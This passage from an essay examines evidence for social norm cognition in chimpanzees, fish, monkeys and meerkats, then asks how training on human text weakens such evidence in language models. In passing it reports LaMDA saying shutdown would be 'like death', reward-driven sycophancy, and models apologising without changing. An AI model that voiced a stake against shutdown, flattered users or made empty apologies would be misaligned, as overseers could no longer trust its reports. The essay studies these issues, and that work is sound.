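Some bystanders opened the trapdoor, but no more often after a theft than when the experimenter had taken the food. High-ranking bystanders were no more likely to punish than low-ranking ones, and being a close relative of the victim made no difference. Chimpanzees punished consistently only when they were dominant and a subordinate had stolen their own food.

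The comparison condition is essential because chimpanzees also pull ropes for reasons other than punishment. In an earlier study, *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table and sent the food on it out of everyone's reach. According to Kenneally, in *Simian crime and punishment*, the chimpanzees pulled it about 30% of the time when they could see the food but not reach it, even if no other chimpanzee was eating it. Someone who only counted pulls would have mistaken many of these for punishment. The chimpanzees pulled significantly more often when another chimpanzee had taken the food from them, but not when they were merely worse off than their neighbour.

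So chimpanzees do use such a device against a thief when they are the victim. This makes it unlikely that Riedl's bystanders failed to act because they didn't understand the rope. *Restorative Justice in Children* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) found that three-year-old children, by contrast, intervened for a victim as often as for themselves.

### Was it a fair test?

The primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that a chimpanzee could have punished the thief in this experiment, but he doubted that its failure to do so showed much. He pointed out that apes can rarely take away another's food without getting it themselves. Early experiments had also suggested that chimpanzees don't spontaneously help or imitate each other, and better ones later found that they do. He wanted to see how humans would behave in the same set-up if nobody explained it to them. Jensen replied that science advances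 by disconfirming hypotheses, and asked why there is so little evidence of chimpanzees punishing on behalf of others if they do it.

Dominant chimpanzees did punish in this task when their own food was stolen, which partly answers the complaint that the task was unnatural. Fear could still explain why bystanders didn't punish. The cages kept the thief from hitting back during the test, but a bystander that expected to meet the thief again might still have preferred not to intervene.

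Scienceline's *Chimpanzee justice* (2012) reports another objection, that stealing a meal may be too minor an offence. Human bystanders don't usually punish someone for taking the last biscuit either. A victim can be furious about a loss that breaks no rule, so the theft may not have violated a norm even though the victims evidently minded losing their food, which National Geographic notes chimpanzees prize. If chimpanzees have no norm against taking food from others, the experiment is little evidence about whether they have other norms.

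The bystander could also respond only by opening the trapdoor, which made the thief lose the food but did not return it to the victim. An ape that cared about the victim would therefore have had little reason to open it. The three-year-olds in the later study preferred to return things to their owner when they could.

Chimpanzees have more options in an open group. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes a study in which a small group could work together for food over 94 hour-long sessions. The chimpanzees cooperated 3,565 times, five times as often as they competed. They preferred to work with tolerant partners and reacted badly when chimpanzees that had done none of the work tried to steal the food. A third chimpanzee, usually one of the more dominant, intervened 14 times, or about once every seven sessions.

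These observations show that Riedl and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that chimpanzees never intervene against an individual that has not wronged them. They are weaker evidence of a norm, because a group member that intervenes may want to keep the food coming or to show who is in charge. Riedl's apparatus ruled out the first motive, but it remains possible in the open group.

Chimpanzees will make an effort to see an offender suffer. *Vengeance is sweet and expensive*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes an experiment at Leipzig Zoo in which one keeper regularly fed the chimpanzees and another took their food away. Somebody then pretended to beat each keeper with a stick. The chimpanzees had to open a heavy door to the next room to keep watching. A significant number opened it to see the unpleasant keeper beaten, but they refused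 to open it for the friendly keeper's beating and protested strongly instead.

These chimpanzees gave something up, unlike the babies who crushed a shape by looking at it. But the keeper had taken food from them, so *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) treats the result as evidence about punishment by victims. If chimpanzees also opened the door when the keeper had taken food only from strangers, a personal grudge could not explain their behavior.

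### Fish that punish cheats

Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, look much more like bystanders who punish than chimpanzees do. They eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. A client often swims away when a cleaner bites it for mucus. When a male and a female clean the same client, each has a reason to bite first, because the biter gets the mucus and both lose the client.

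In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary reported an experiment that gave cleaner wrasse plexiglass plates of food in place of client fish. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Male cleaner wrasse punish cheating females*, fish flake stood for parasites and prawn for mucus, and the researchers removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the females had caused the plate's removal, and females were less likely to eat prawn after a chase.

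When a female cleaner wrasse bites a client fish to eat its mucus, the male attacks her, although he has lost no mucus himself, and she behaves better afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably the clearest evidence of third-party punishment in animals. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the male thinks biting clients is wrong.

A male cleaner fish chases a cheating female mainly because he loses a meal when she cheats. In *Reluctant hero* (2010), a press release about the experiment, Nichola Raihani says the males "are not really sticking up for the clients". If third-party punishment has to come from someone whom the wrong did not affect, the male doesn't qualify, because the cheating harms him too. His chasing also fits a standard biological definition of punishment that Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, take from Clutton-Brock and Parker. Under this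 definition, one animal cheats and so lowers its partner's payoff. The partner then accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and benefits when the cheat cooperates more in future. The definition doesn't require a standard of conduct.

The punishment is also one-sided. Males, which are larger, chase females that cheat, but a norm against biting clients would presumably apply to males too. Many human norms favour the strong, so this does not rule out a norm, but it makes the simpler explanation more plausible.

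In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) put a partition between the male and female in each of 12 pairs. They gave the female a plate with 12 flake items and two prawn items, took it away when she ate prawn, and then let the male in. Males were more likely to punish females that had eaten fewer flake items before cheating. This held whether the partition was transparent or opaque, so the males were not simply reacting to seeing the females cheat. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that females behave differently after cheating and that males respond to this.

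The females held back from eating prawn more when the male could see them, eating an average of 4.5 flake items first, compared with 3.6 when he could not. The difference was larger for females with more punitive partners. Part of this difference may have come from whether the female could see the male, because the opaque partition that blocked his view also hid him from her. In another experiment, females could choose to feed behind a transparent or an opaque barrier. When the male was able to watch, they tended at first to choose the opaque one, but this preference later reversed, perhaps because males punished them more for feeding behind the opaque barrier.

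When one partner enforces a pattern and the other follows it mainly when watched, the pattern has some of the social maintenance that Westra and colleagues look for. Neither fish has to think in terms of norms for this to happen. Researchers could test whether the male cares about anything beyond his meal by leaving him a plate of his own when the female cheats. But if he still chased her, he might be protecting his position. Female cleaner wrasse can change sex and become rivals, which is why Raihani and colleagues planned to study the threat that similar-sized females pose.

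Cleaner fish are a problem for anyone who treats punishment by a bystander as sufficient evidence of norms, because they meet that criterion while Riedl's chimpanzees do not. People who accept the chimpanzees' failure but dismiss the fish must be using another criterion, and the most defensible candidate is whether the punisher had anything to gain. Riedl's apparatus has faults, but it is valuable for testing this because punishment by a bystander would have been hard to explain by an interest in the food.

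Several other animal cases have the same weakness. Raihani and Bshary mention fights between neighbouring groups of vervet monkeys, in which females punish males that don't join in and males punish females that start the fighting. Both sexes have a stake in how the fight goes. Worker ants and bees stop their nestmates from reproducing, but natural selection can favour this through benefits to the workers' relatives.

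Human punishment may be nearly as self-interested as animal punishment. Raihani and Bshary cite a one-round game in which players could pay to fine each other, and people who had contributed nothing to a common pot punished as much as those who had contributed. They think punishers often want to reduce the gap between themselves and others, or to get ahead. A fine usually costs the target more than the punisher, so it can serve either purpose even if the target never behaves better. Human punishment therefore also needs controls for self-interest before it counts as good evidence of norm cognition.

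### Breaking up fights

Chimpanzees sometimes stop a fight without taking sides, which primatologists call policing. Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, studied a group in which policing was common. New females had recently joined, and two males had swapped ranks. Only the two highest-ranking males policed, and whether they did depended strongly on how complex the conflict was. In three other groups, policing was rare but became more common when the group was unstable, and high-ranking females did it too.

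The chimpanzees policed fights between males, between females, and between the sexes. This is evidence against the idea that males police to keep their rivals down, because then only males would police, and they would intervene only in fights between males. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that policing mainly serves to keep the group stable and that it may reflect "community concern", though they want more data because policing is so rare.

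Even if policing keeps the group stable, a chimpanzee that breaks up a fight may just dislike the noise. Researchers could test this by comparing how it responds to fights and to equally loud and disruptive play. A chimpanzee that wants quiet should interrupt both, while one that objects to fighting should interrupt only the fights. Even then, it might be acting out of concern for whoever is getting hurt rather than enforcing a norm.

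Policing also fits the criterion of third-party punishment imperfectly, because an intervener that takes no side does not single out a wrongdoer. It could be enforcing a norm against fighting, which both fighters have broken, but not a norm against starting a fight. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, a study of rhesus macaques, questions whether policing has to be impartial and argues that interventions on one side can also help control conflict. Such interventions would be better evidence of a norm if monkeys regularly opposed whoever had started the fight, even if it was a relative or ally.

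### Films of infanticide

In the 2015 study of bystander reactions, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees. The viewers looked longer at attacks on an infant than at fights between adults or a group hunting monkeys. This suggests that they noticed something special about harming infants. It also fits with how chimpanzees treat infants in their own group, tolerating behavior that they would not accept from older animals.

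However, the infanticide films did not generally make the chimpanzees more agitated. The team proposed that uninvolved chimpanzees detect a violation but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group. This is possible, but it leaves looking times as the only evidence that they detected a violation, and a long look may mean surprise, as it may in babies. Comparing infanticide with other violence shows that violence alone doesn't explain the difference, but an attack on an infant might also be more unusual. A film of an equally rare but harmless act would help to show whether the chimpanzees look longer because an act is unexpected or because it is forbidden.

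### Cucumbers and grapes

Capuchin monkeys seem to protest when they get a worse reward than a neighbour. In an experiment by Brosnan and de Waal (2003), monkeys became less willing to take part when they got cucumber for a task while their partner got a grape. Some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Researchers have since reported similar reactions in chimpanzees, bonobos, dogs and other species, and many have interpreted them as a dislike of inequity.

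The monkey might instead be comparing the cucumber with the grape it can see, no matter who gets the grape. Or it may have expected the person to treat it better, which Engelmann and colleagues (2017) call social disappointment. The three explanations predict different reactions when researchers change the situation.

| What bothers the animal | No partner, but better food in view | A machine hands out unequal food |
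|---|---|---|
| The partner gets more | No protest | Protest |
| Better food is in view | Protest | Protest |
| A person could have given better food | Protest | Little or no protest |

Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees with and without a partner, and with either a person or a machine handing out the food. The chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when it came from a person, but no more often when a partner was present. This fits the social disappointment explanation best.

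*When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain* used a different design to separate the effect of unequal treatment from the effect of seeing better food. Eight pairs of chimpanzees exchanged tokens for food. In one condition, the partner received a grape and the subject a piece of celery. In another, the experimenter showed both of them grapes before each exchange but gave both celery. In two further conditions, both received the same food, either grapes or celery, without being shown anything better. An animal that objects to unequal treatment should react more to the first condition than to the second, because only the first leaves it worse off than its partner. As the title indicates, the chimpanzees sought the best food they could get rather than an equal outcome.

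Ritov and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier experiments on more than a dozen species in which animals could accept or refuse unequal rewards, and found no evidence that animals are averse to inequity. Such refusals are no longer a convincing example of animals insisting on fairness, but the matter isn't entirely settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2025 study by Radovanović and colleagues as a challenge to the social disappointment explanation.

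Social disappointment would still be interesting, because it means the animal has expectations about how a particular person will treat it. If a capuchin stopped protesting once it got used to a stingy experimenter, its expectation would be a prediction. If it kept protesting however often she gave it cucumber, the expectation would look more like a demand, although the capuchin might just have learned that throwing food sometimes gets it what it wants.

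Even if an animal did object to unequal rewards, it would be objecting to its own loss. Someone who thinks that equal work deserves equal reward should also object when they benefit from the inequality or merely witness it. If a third monkey that had already eaten its fill protested when one of two others received a worse reward for the same task, that would therefore be much better evidence of a norm than the monkey throwing away its own cucumber.

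### Meerkats that teach

Biologists usually identify teaching by what it does, without asking what the teacher has in mind. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is There Teaching in Nonhuman Animals?*, proposed a definition with three conditions:

- The teacher changes its behaviour only when a naive observer is present.
- It pays a cost for this, or at least gets no immediate benefit.
- As a result, the observer learns something sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned alone.

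The teacher may encourage or punish the pupil, set an example, or give it a chance to practise. The teacher need not know that the pupil is ignorant or intend it to learn.

Thornton and McAuliffe (2006) showed in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* that meerkats meet this definition. Meerkats eat scorpions, which are dangerous to inexperienced pups. Older group members bring the youngest pups dead scorpions, or live ones whose sting they have removed. As the pups grow, the older meerkats bring more scorpions that are alive and intact. They also watch pups with their prey, nudge the prey if a pup ignores it, and fetch the prey back if it escapes.

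Thornton and McAuliffe played recordings of begging calls to the helpers. Helpers in groups with young pups brought more live prey when they heard the calls of older pups, and helpers in groups with older pups brought more dead prey when they heard the calls of younger ones. The helpers therefore adjusted their lessons to the calls even when the calls didn't match the pups' age. The researchers also gave some pups extra practice with live, stingless scorpions over several days, while their littermates got dead scorpions or boiled egg. The pups given live scorpions later handled a live scorpion better than their littermates did.

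This is good evidence of teaching, and because the definition doesn't mention intentions, the helpers' reliance on the calls doesn't count against it. But nothing in it suggests a norm. A helper gives a pup an easier scorpion, and the pup gets better at killing scorpions. As far as anyone knows, helpers would have no reason to correct a pup that found its own safe way to kill one. Success at the task is enough to explain what the pups learn, and their survival is enough to explain why natural selection favours the teaching.

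Meerkats' lessons in handling prey would be better evidence of a norm if the method taught had no practical advantage, as with the rules that five-year-olds made up and taught to newcomers. An observer would have to find two groups with different but equally effective methods. If helpers took prey away from pups that used the other group's method, even when the pup was about to succeed, they would be concerned with more than whether the pup got to eat.

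### Newcomers that change their diet

Animals also follow local customs, sometimes even when they already know another way. Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013) gave groups of wild vervet monkeys corn dyed blue or pink, and made one colour taste bad so that some groups came to prefer blue and others pink. When the researchers later offered both colours without the bad taste, infants ate the colour their group preferred. Males that moved to a group with the opposite preference tended to switch, even though their old colour was still available.

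The males may have taken the residents' choice as evidence about the food (informational conformity) or gone along because of how the residents would otherwise react (normative conformity). The informational explanation remains possible even though the males had eaten their old colour safely for a long time, because they had eaten it somewhere else. A colour that was good in one place might be bad in another, and they knew from experience that dyed corn can taste foul.

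Even a slight suspicion that the local pink corn is bad can give a newcomer used to eating pink a good reason to switch to blue. Suppose the newcomer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that pink corn is bad here, and has no reason to suspect the blue. Suppose also that the residents would certainly eat blue if pink were bad, and would be equally likely to have settled on either colour if both were fine. Once the newcomer sees that they all eat blue, the chance that pink is bad rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. As long as there is enough blue corn for everyone, the newcomer loses almost nothing by switching, so even a small risk makes it sensible, without any fear of disapproval.

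To separate the two kinds of conformity, researchers have to change either what the newcomer knows or who can see it.

| Observation | If the conformity is informational | If it is normative |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer learns for itself that both colours are good here | It starts to eat both | It keeps to the local colour, at least in company |
| The newcomer feeds where no resident can see it | It keeps to the local colour | It may go back to its old colour |
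| A resident sees somebody eat the other colour | It has no reason to treat the eater worse | It avoids, threatens or excludes the eater |

The private test is more informative when the newcomer goes back to its old colour of corn. If it sticks to the local one, it may believe that this colour is safer, it may have formed a habit, or it may have come to follow the custom for its own sake. The residents' reaction is therefore the most direct evidence of normative conformity, because the newcomer's choice can't depend on social pressure if the residents don't apply any. An observer would also have to rule out competition for food. Residents that chase a newcomer away from blue corn as readily as from pink are defending their food.

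A monkey that ate blue corn only to avoid a beating would show normative conformity without norm cognition, like the female cleaner fish that behaves better when the male can see her.

### The cross-arm walk

Food customs could always reflect something useful that the residents know. This is less plausible for customs with no apparent use, such as wearing a blade of grass in the ear, which chimpanzees in one group took up. Goldsborough and colleagues (2021) studied a zoo group in which females had a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. When two new females joined the group, one took up the cross-arm walk soon after she arrived, and the other did not. Some time later, the one that had taken it up seemed better integrated.

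A newcomer could hardly have thought that this was the best way to get around, so the ordinary informational explanation is weak here. There were only two newcomers, and they may have differed in other ways, so the case is also weak evidence that the others rewarded her for doing as they did. A sociable female might both copy her companions and make friends easily. She might also have spent more time with the residents from the start and picked up their walk because she saw more of it.

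To find out, researchers would have to record how the residents treated each newcomer day by day. The copying probably helped a newcomer fit in if the residents began to groom her or sit with her more often only after she first walked with crossed arms, but probably not if they were already friendly. The researchers would need to observe several more newcomers to rule out coincidence.

Andrews calls a pattern of behaviour an animal social norm if it meets three conditions: members of the community show it, individuals choose to conform to it, and they expect others to conform and will sanction those who don't. The cross-arm walk meets the first condition. The newcomer's adoption of it may meet the second, since the other female's behaviour suggests that a newcomer could do without it. Nobody has shown that the third holds. The other female's weaker position in the group could be a mild sanction,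 but it could also be what often happens to a stranger who keeps to herself.

Dogs at play provide a better example of exclusion. The biologist Marc Bekoff and his colleagues argue that play between dogs has rules. A larger dog is supposed to hold back with a smaller one, and others tend to exclude dogs that play too roughly. Here the exclusion comes after the unpopular behaviour. But a rough dog hurts its partners, so they have good reason to avoid it whether or not there is a rule. The evidence for a rule would be stronger if dogs that had only watched the rough play, and were too big to get hurt, still refused to play with the offender.

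The cross-arm walk avoids that difficulty because a chimpanzee that walks normally takes nobody's food and hurts nobody. Only females do the cross-arm walk, which also allows a stricter test. If the residents became less friendly towards a female that walked normally but not towards a male that did the same, they would be treating the same movement differently according to who made it, as the three-year-olds did with Max and Henri. Their reaction to the female might still only be surprise. But if they went on treating her worse after seeing her walk normally for months, surprise would become a less likely explanation.

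## How training on human text weakens the inference

The apes, monkeys and fish in these experiments may have acted out of hunger, fear or dislike, but they had not learned from text how norm followers behave. Language models are trained on text that describes this behavior, and this text confound affects all four criteria, though not equally.

### What makes a sign evidence

A sign is evidence of a capacity to the degree that it is more likely when the capacity is present than when it is absent. Even a sign that nearly always accompanies the capacity is very weak evidence if it would also have appeared without it.

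For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain ape has norm cognition. Suppose also that in her experiment, an ape with norm cognition would have an 80% chance of protesting, and an ape without it would have a 10% chance, perhaps out of annoyance. If the ape protests, the chance that it has norm cognition rises to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 67%.

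She then tests a language model, again starting from a 20% chance that it has norm cognition. A model with norm cognition would protest with a probability of 0.9, but a model without it would still do so with a probability of 0.85, because it has learned what people say in such situations. A protest now raises the chance only to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.85), or about 21%.

| Subject (invented numbers) | Protests if it has norm cognition | Protests if it doesn't | Chance of norm cognition after a protest | After silence |
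|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% | 5% |
| Language model | 0.9 | 0.85 | 21% | 14% |

The model protests more readily than the ape, but its protest is only very weak evidence that it has norm cognition. That weakness isn't evidence that the model lacks norm cognition. A researcher who thought the model was 60% likely to have norm cognition before seeing the protest would put the likelihood at about 61% afterward.

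Collecting more signs also helps less for the model than for the ape. A second, independent sign as strong as the ape's protest would raise the probability for the ape from 67% to 94%. Ten independent signs like the model's protest would raise its probability only to 31%. The model's signs probably aren't independent, since a model can learn about protest, punishment and teaching from the same stories.

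### Gaming, facsimiles and a rat that cannot read

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the same problem for feelings, which they call the gaming problem, in an essay carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023). Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be "exactly like death". From a person, such a statement would be evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel. But LaMDA's training text contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. Gaming in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive.

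Gaming reduces a marker's evidential value gradually, and removes it entirely only when the marker is equally likely with and without the capacity. Andrews and Birch therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a marker loses its evidential value when it is open to gaming. They also point out that the problem isn't limited to words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, and its expressions are no evidence of pain. Similarly, an AI agent that fines a thief might be copying human behaviour just as much as one that scolds him.

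In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch asks whether markers of sentience appear because a system is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us. A model can show markers of norm cognition without having learned to persuade anyone. For example, it can scold a queue-jumper simply because people in its training text respond that way.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) raise a related worry about moral judgement, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They call this the facsimile problem. Their co-author Joshua May, in the UAB Reporter (2026), distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. So asking a model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons may be imitations too.

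The team recommends changing the details of a case to see which ones affect the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but less so when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A model whose answer changed with the day would be responding to an irrelevant detail. Passing is less informative than failing, because people write about surprise parties and the model may have learned the answer from their writing.

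*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explicitly compares AI agents with animals. Rats given inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks even when they can, and psychologists use them as a model of depression. Schulz and Scheuber note that the rat "has read no description of the failure it shows". GPT-4, by contrast, had been trained on a great deal of text about anxiety before other researchers gave it stories of traumatic events followed by an anxiety questionnaire. Its anxiety score rose after the stories and fell part of the way back after a relaxation text.

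Schulz and Scheuber also propose a way to check whether text alone could explain such a result. They asked language models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. Three models predicted both the direction and the approximate size of the rise and the fall. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 had an anxious state or only continued familiar text, because both would produce the same answers. They also audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out text continuation as an explanation.

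Before testing a model for norm cognition, researchers could ask people who know the literature, or other models, to predict its responses. If they can predict that it will object when the puppet Max breaks the rules, the objection will be weak evidence of norm cognition.

### Where the confound comes from

A model can pick up the signs of norm cognition from pretraining text, published experiments, post-training or its prompt. Researchers need different checks for each source.

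Pretraining text includes many descriptions of people following rules and reacting to those who break them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* discusses an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues asked models questions they could answer correctly, but first showed them the same wrong answer from several other "participants". Many models switched to the wrong answer, although they had not been told to agree and the participants, who existed only as text in the prompt, could not reward or shun them. Post-training reduced this tendency sharply in two model families and slightly in two others that had conformed little to begin with. The conformity therefore probably came from pretraining. The paper calls this an "emulated stake", meaning that the model acts as though agreement mattered to it.

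A more specific problem with published experiments is that a model may recognise the test and give the answer it has read. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle said the mother had died in the crash. People make similar mistakes, as when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, but the riddle shows how a familiar question can trigger a learned answer.

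Changing a few names may not stop a model from recognising a familiar puzzle. In a simulation based on the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar, researchers shortened the bar's name to "Bar". The models behaved as before, but they may still have recognised the puzzle from its structure. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, it is unclear how different a new version has to be, and developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check what a model has read.

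Post-training can make a model more or less likely to protest. If developers reward it for correcting mistakes and objecting to harmful requests, it will do so more often, whether or not it treats anything as forbidden. Rewarding answers that people like can have the opposite effect, because it is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Schulz and Scheuber add that rewards can strengthen a character the model already knows from text. A model might then scold a wrongdoer because that fits the character of a conscientious assistant.

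To test whether such training does more than reading would, they suggest giving the training examples in the prompt to a copy of the model without that training. If this copy behaves the same way, a description was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training may have added something, provided the copy can follow such descriptions in other tasks.

Instructions in the prompt are the easiest source to check, since researchers write them and can remove them. An agent that punishes cheats after being told to keep the group honest may only be following that instruction. Subtler hints are harder to judge. For example, a researcher might warn the agent that nobody will listen to it if it says something inappropriate, without defining "inappropriate". The agent then has to rely on its training to decide what the word covers, so removing direct instructions doesn't remove the influence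 of text.

### The four criteria under the confound

Pretraining and post-training weaken the evidence from protest the most. The controls that make protest convincing in children also work less well on models. The daxing game ruled out the possibility that children protested because they disliked Max's movement. But anyone who understands the story would expect an objection only when Max breaks a rule, so a model that merely continued the story would pass both conditions.

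Third-party punishment is especially open to influence from the prompt and from published experiments, because the prompt usually states that the model can punish and what it would lose by doing so. Losing points also means little unless points matter to the model. The training text may also exaggerate how often people punish, possibly because people write more often about the times when somebody stepped in. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predict more punishment and intervention than people report, while in most social situations people do nothing. A model that punishes a stranger's offence may therefore be reproducing an exaggerated picture of human behaviour.

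Post-training is the main problem with using teaching as evidence of norm cognition. Developers reward assistants for clear explanations, so an explanation is no sign that the model cares how others behave. It would be better evidence if the model corrected a pupil who got the right result in the wrong way, but people also write about things like the proper way to hold chopsticks, so the model could have learned to make such corrections from text.

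The criterion of distinguishing what is required from what is common is weakened mostly by the wording of the pretraining text. People write that drivers "must" stop at a red light and that they "usually" drink coffee in the morning, so a model can sort familiar acts correctly by remembering these words. This wouldn't help with an invented norm, such as the one about the lid on the village well, because the model would have to work out from the villagers' reactions which act they required. It could rely on having read that people shun rule-breakers, but applying this to a new case is close to norm cognition itself. Meeting the criterion is therefore stronger evidence when the norm is unfamiliar, as with the purely synthetic norms in *Reading the Room* (2026).

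### Children learn from talk too

Children's protests may also partly repeat what they have heard adults say. If learning from language weakens the evidence from models, it should weaken the evidence from children as well.

People learn norms from language too, which is one reason to study infants and animals. But a three-year-old has not read reports of the daxing game, and she also learns when her parents stop her from misbehaving and when other children refuse to play with her.

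How someone learned a response can matter even when the response looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, others watched someone else receive one, and others were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted fearfully when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. The experiment tested fear rather than norm cognition, but it shows that learning from a description can leave out something that learning from experience provides.

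Some researchers suggest that people, too, follow norms by completing patterns, asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) warns against concluding that human minds work like language models just because the two produce similar language. The theory needs independent evidence about people. Without it, its supporters are assuming that similar protests come from similar minds, which is the point in dispute.

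### Learning the capacity from text

Learning from text might also produce norm cognition itself. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explaining a model's behaviour by its training undermines a mental explanation only if the two explanations compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task, so a model trained to predict may learn to reason. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations compete for conscious experience, because a model can learn to describe pain from text without feeling any.

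Norm cognition seems to fall between these cases. A model could learn from text to tell required acts from common ones, because predicting how people in a story will treat an offender gives it practice in making that distinction. But Sripada and Stich think that norms also involve a motive to comply and to punish. A model could describe this motive without having it, just as it could describe pain without feeling it. The gaming problem is therefore more serious for the motive than for the ability.

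Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also object to calling models "just" predictors of text. They argue that a simple goal can produce a complex mind. Natural selection favours reproduction, but nobody concludes that humans are "just next-child producers". They add that critics who attribute a model's success to memory rarely show how much it relies on memory, or why this would rule out cognition, given that people also rely on memory in reasoning tasks.

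These are good reasons to take the possibility of norm cognition in models seriously, but they don't make a model's protest more informative. If these reasons persuaded the researcher in the invented example to start with an estimate of 50% instead of 20%, the protest would still raise it only to 51%.

Grzankowski and colleagues also object that "it learned this from text" can explain any output afterwards but predicts none in advance. This objection is fair against the vaguest form of the confound. Schulz and Scheuber's method partly answers it by having readers of the literature make predictions without having seen the result.

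### Is the confound a double standard?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two biases in how language models are evaluated. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it used a different method from humans. They say that researchers often look for reasons to discount a model's successes but seldom look for reasons to excuse its failures. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. When the models were given a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

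Comparative psychologists have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues. They also describe experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. The dogs turned out to have been distracted by the container used to move the reward.

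Discounting a model's protest because of its training text is not necessarily a double standard. Researchers can apply the same standard to apes, children and models by asking how likely the protest would be without norm cognition. The answer depends on how the subject learned. A model trained on text in which people protest may produce similar protests without norm cognition, just as a student who has already seen an exam paper may do well without understanding the subject.

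The charge of bias is more convincing when a model stays silent, because a model trained to be agreeable might detect a violation without mentioning it. If researchers don't treat children's silence in the traffic-light experiment as ignorance of the rules, they shouldn't automatically treat a model's silence that way. Critics who attribute every success to training text should also say what result would change their minds. Andrews and Birch would look for features of a system's inner workings that it cannot imitate, but they admit that researchers can't yet tell from current theories of consciousness which features matter.

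### Do language models lack normative attitudes?

Some philosophers argue that current language models have no normative attitudes, which people use to distinguish correct thoughts and acts from incorrect ones and to regulate themselves and others. For example, we attribute beliefs to other people partly to justify what they do, and we monitor our own thinking partly to correct it. The philosophers note that models do worse than humans at understanding others and at monitoring their own thinking, and they attribute both weaknesses to this lack. They think developers could build these attitudes into models but have held back for ethical and political reasons. A system that had them might deserve something like the status of a person, which would make it awkward to use as a tool.

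The argument is testable. Its explanation would look doubtful if models caught up with humans on these tasks without anyone deliberately giving them normative attitudes. But the models' weaknesses alone don't prove much, because a model may fail a social task for reasons unrelated to norms.

The claim that developers have held back is also weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that many models conform to a majority, though nobody set out to make them do so. Training might produce normative attitudes unintentionally too, whatever developers think of the consequences. A system that enforces norms might not deserve the status of a person, since this may depend on other things, such as whether it can suffer.

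It is harder to say what would show that a model does have normative attitudes. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that being committed to a norm takes more than tending to follow it. At a minimum, the person must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism for breaking it.

Language models can easily criticise themselves in words, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that they may apologise and promise to change without changing their behaviour. The text confound therefore applies to apologies as it does to protests. The evidence would be better if, after criticism, a model also stopped breaking the rule in situations its critic hadn't mentioned. This could still be sycophancy towards the critic, so researchers would need to check whether the model also followed the rule with users who had never objected.

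## Punishment games played by language models

A language model can condemn a wrongdoer without giving anything up, but in economic punishment games a player has to give up points to penalise someone. Economists designed these games for people, and researchers now run them on language models.

### A game for bystanders

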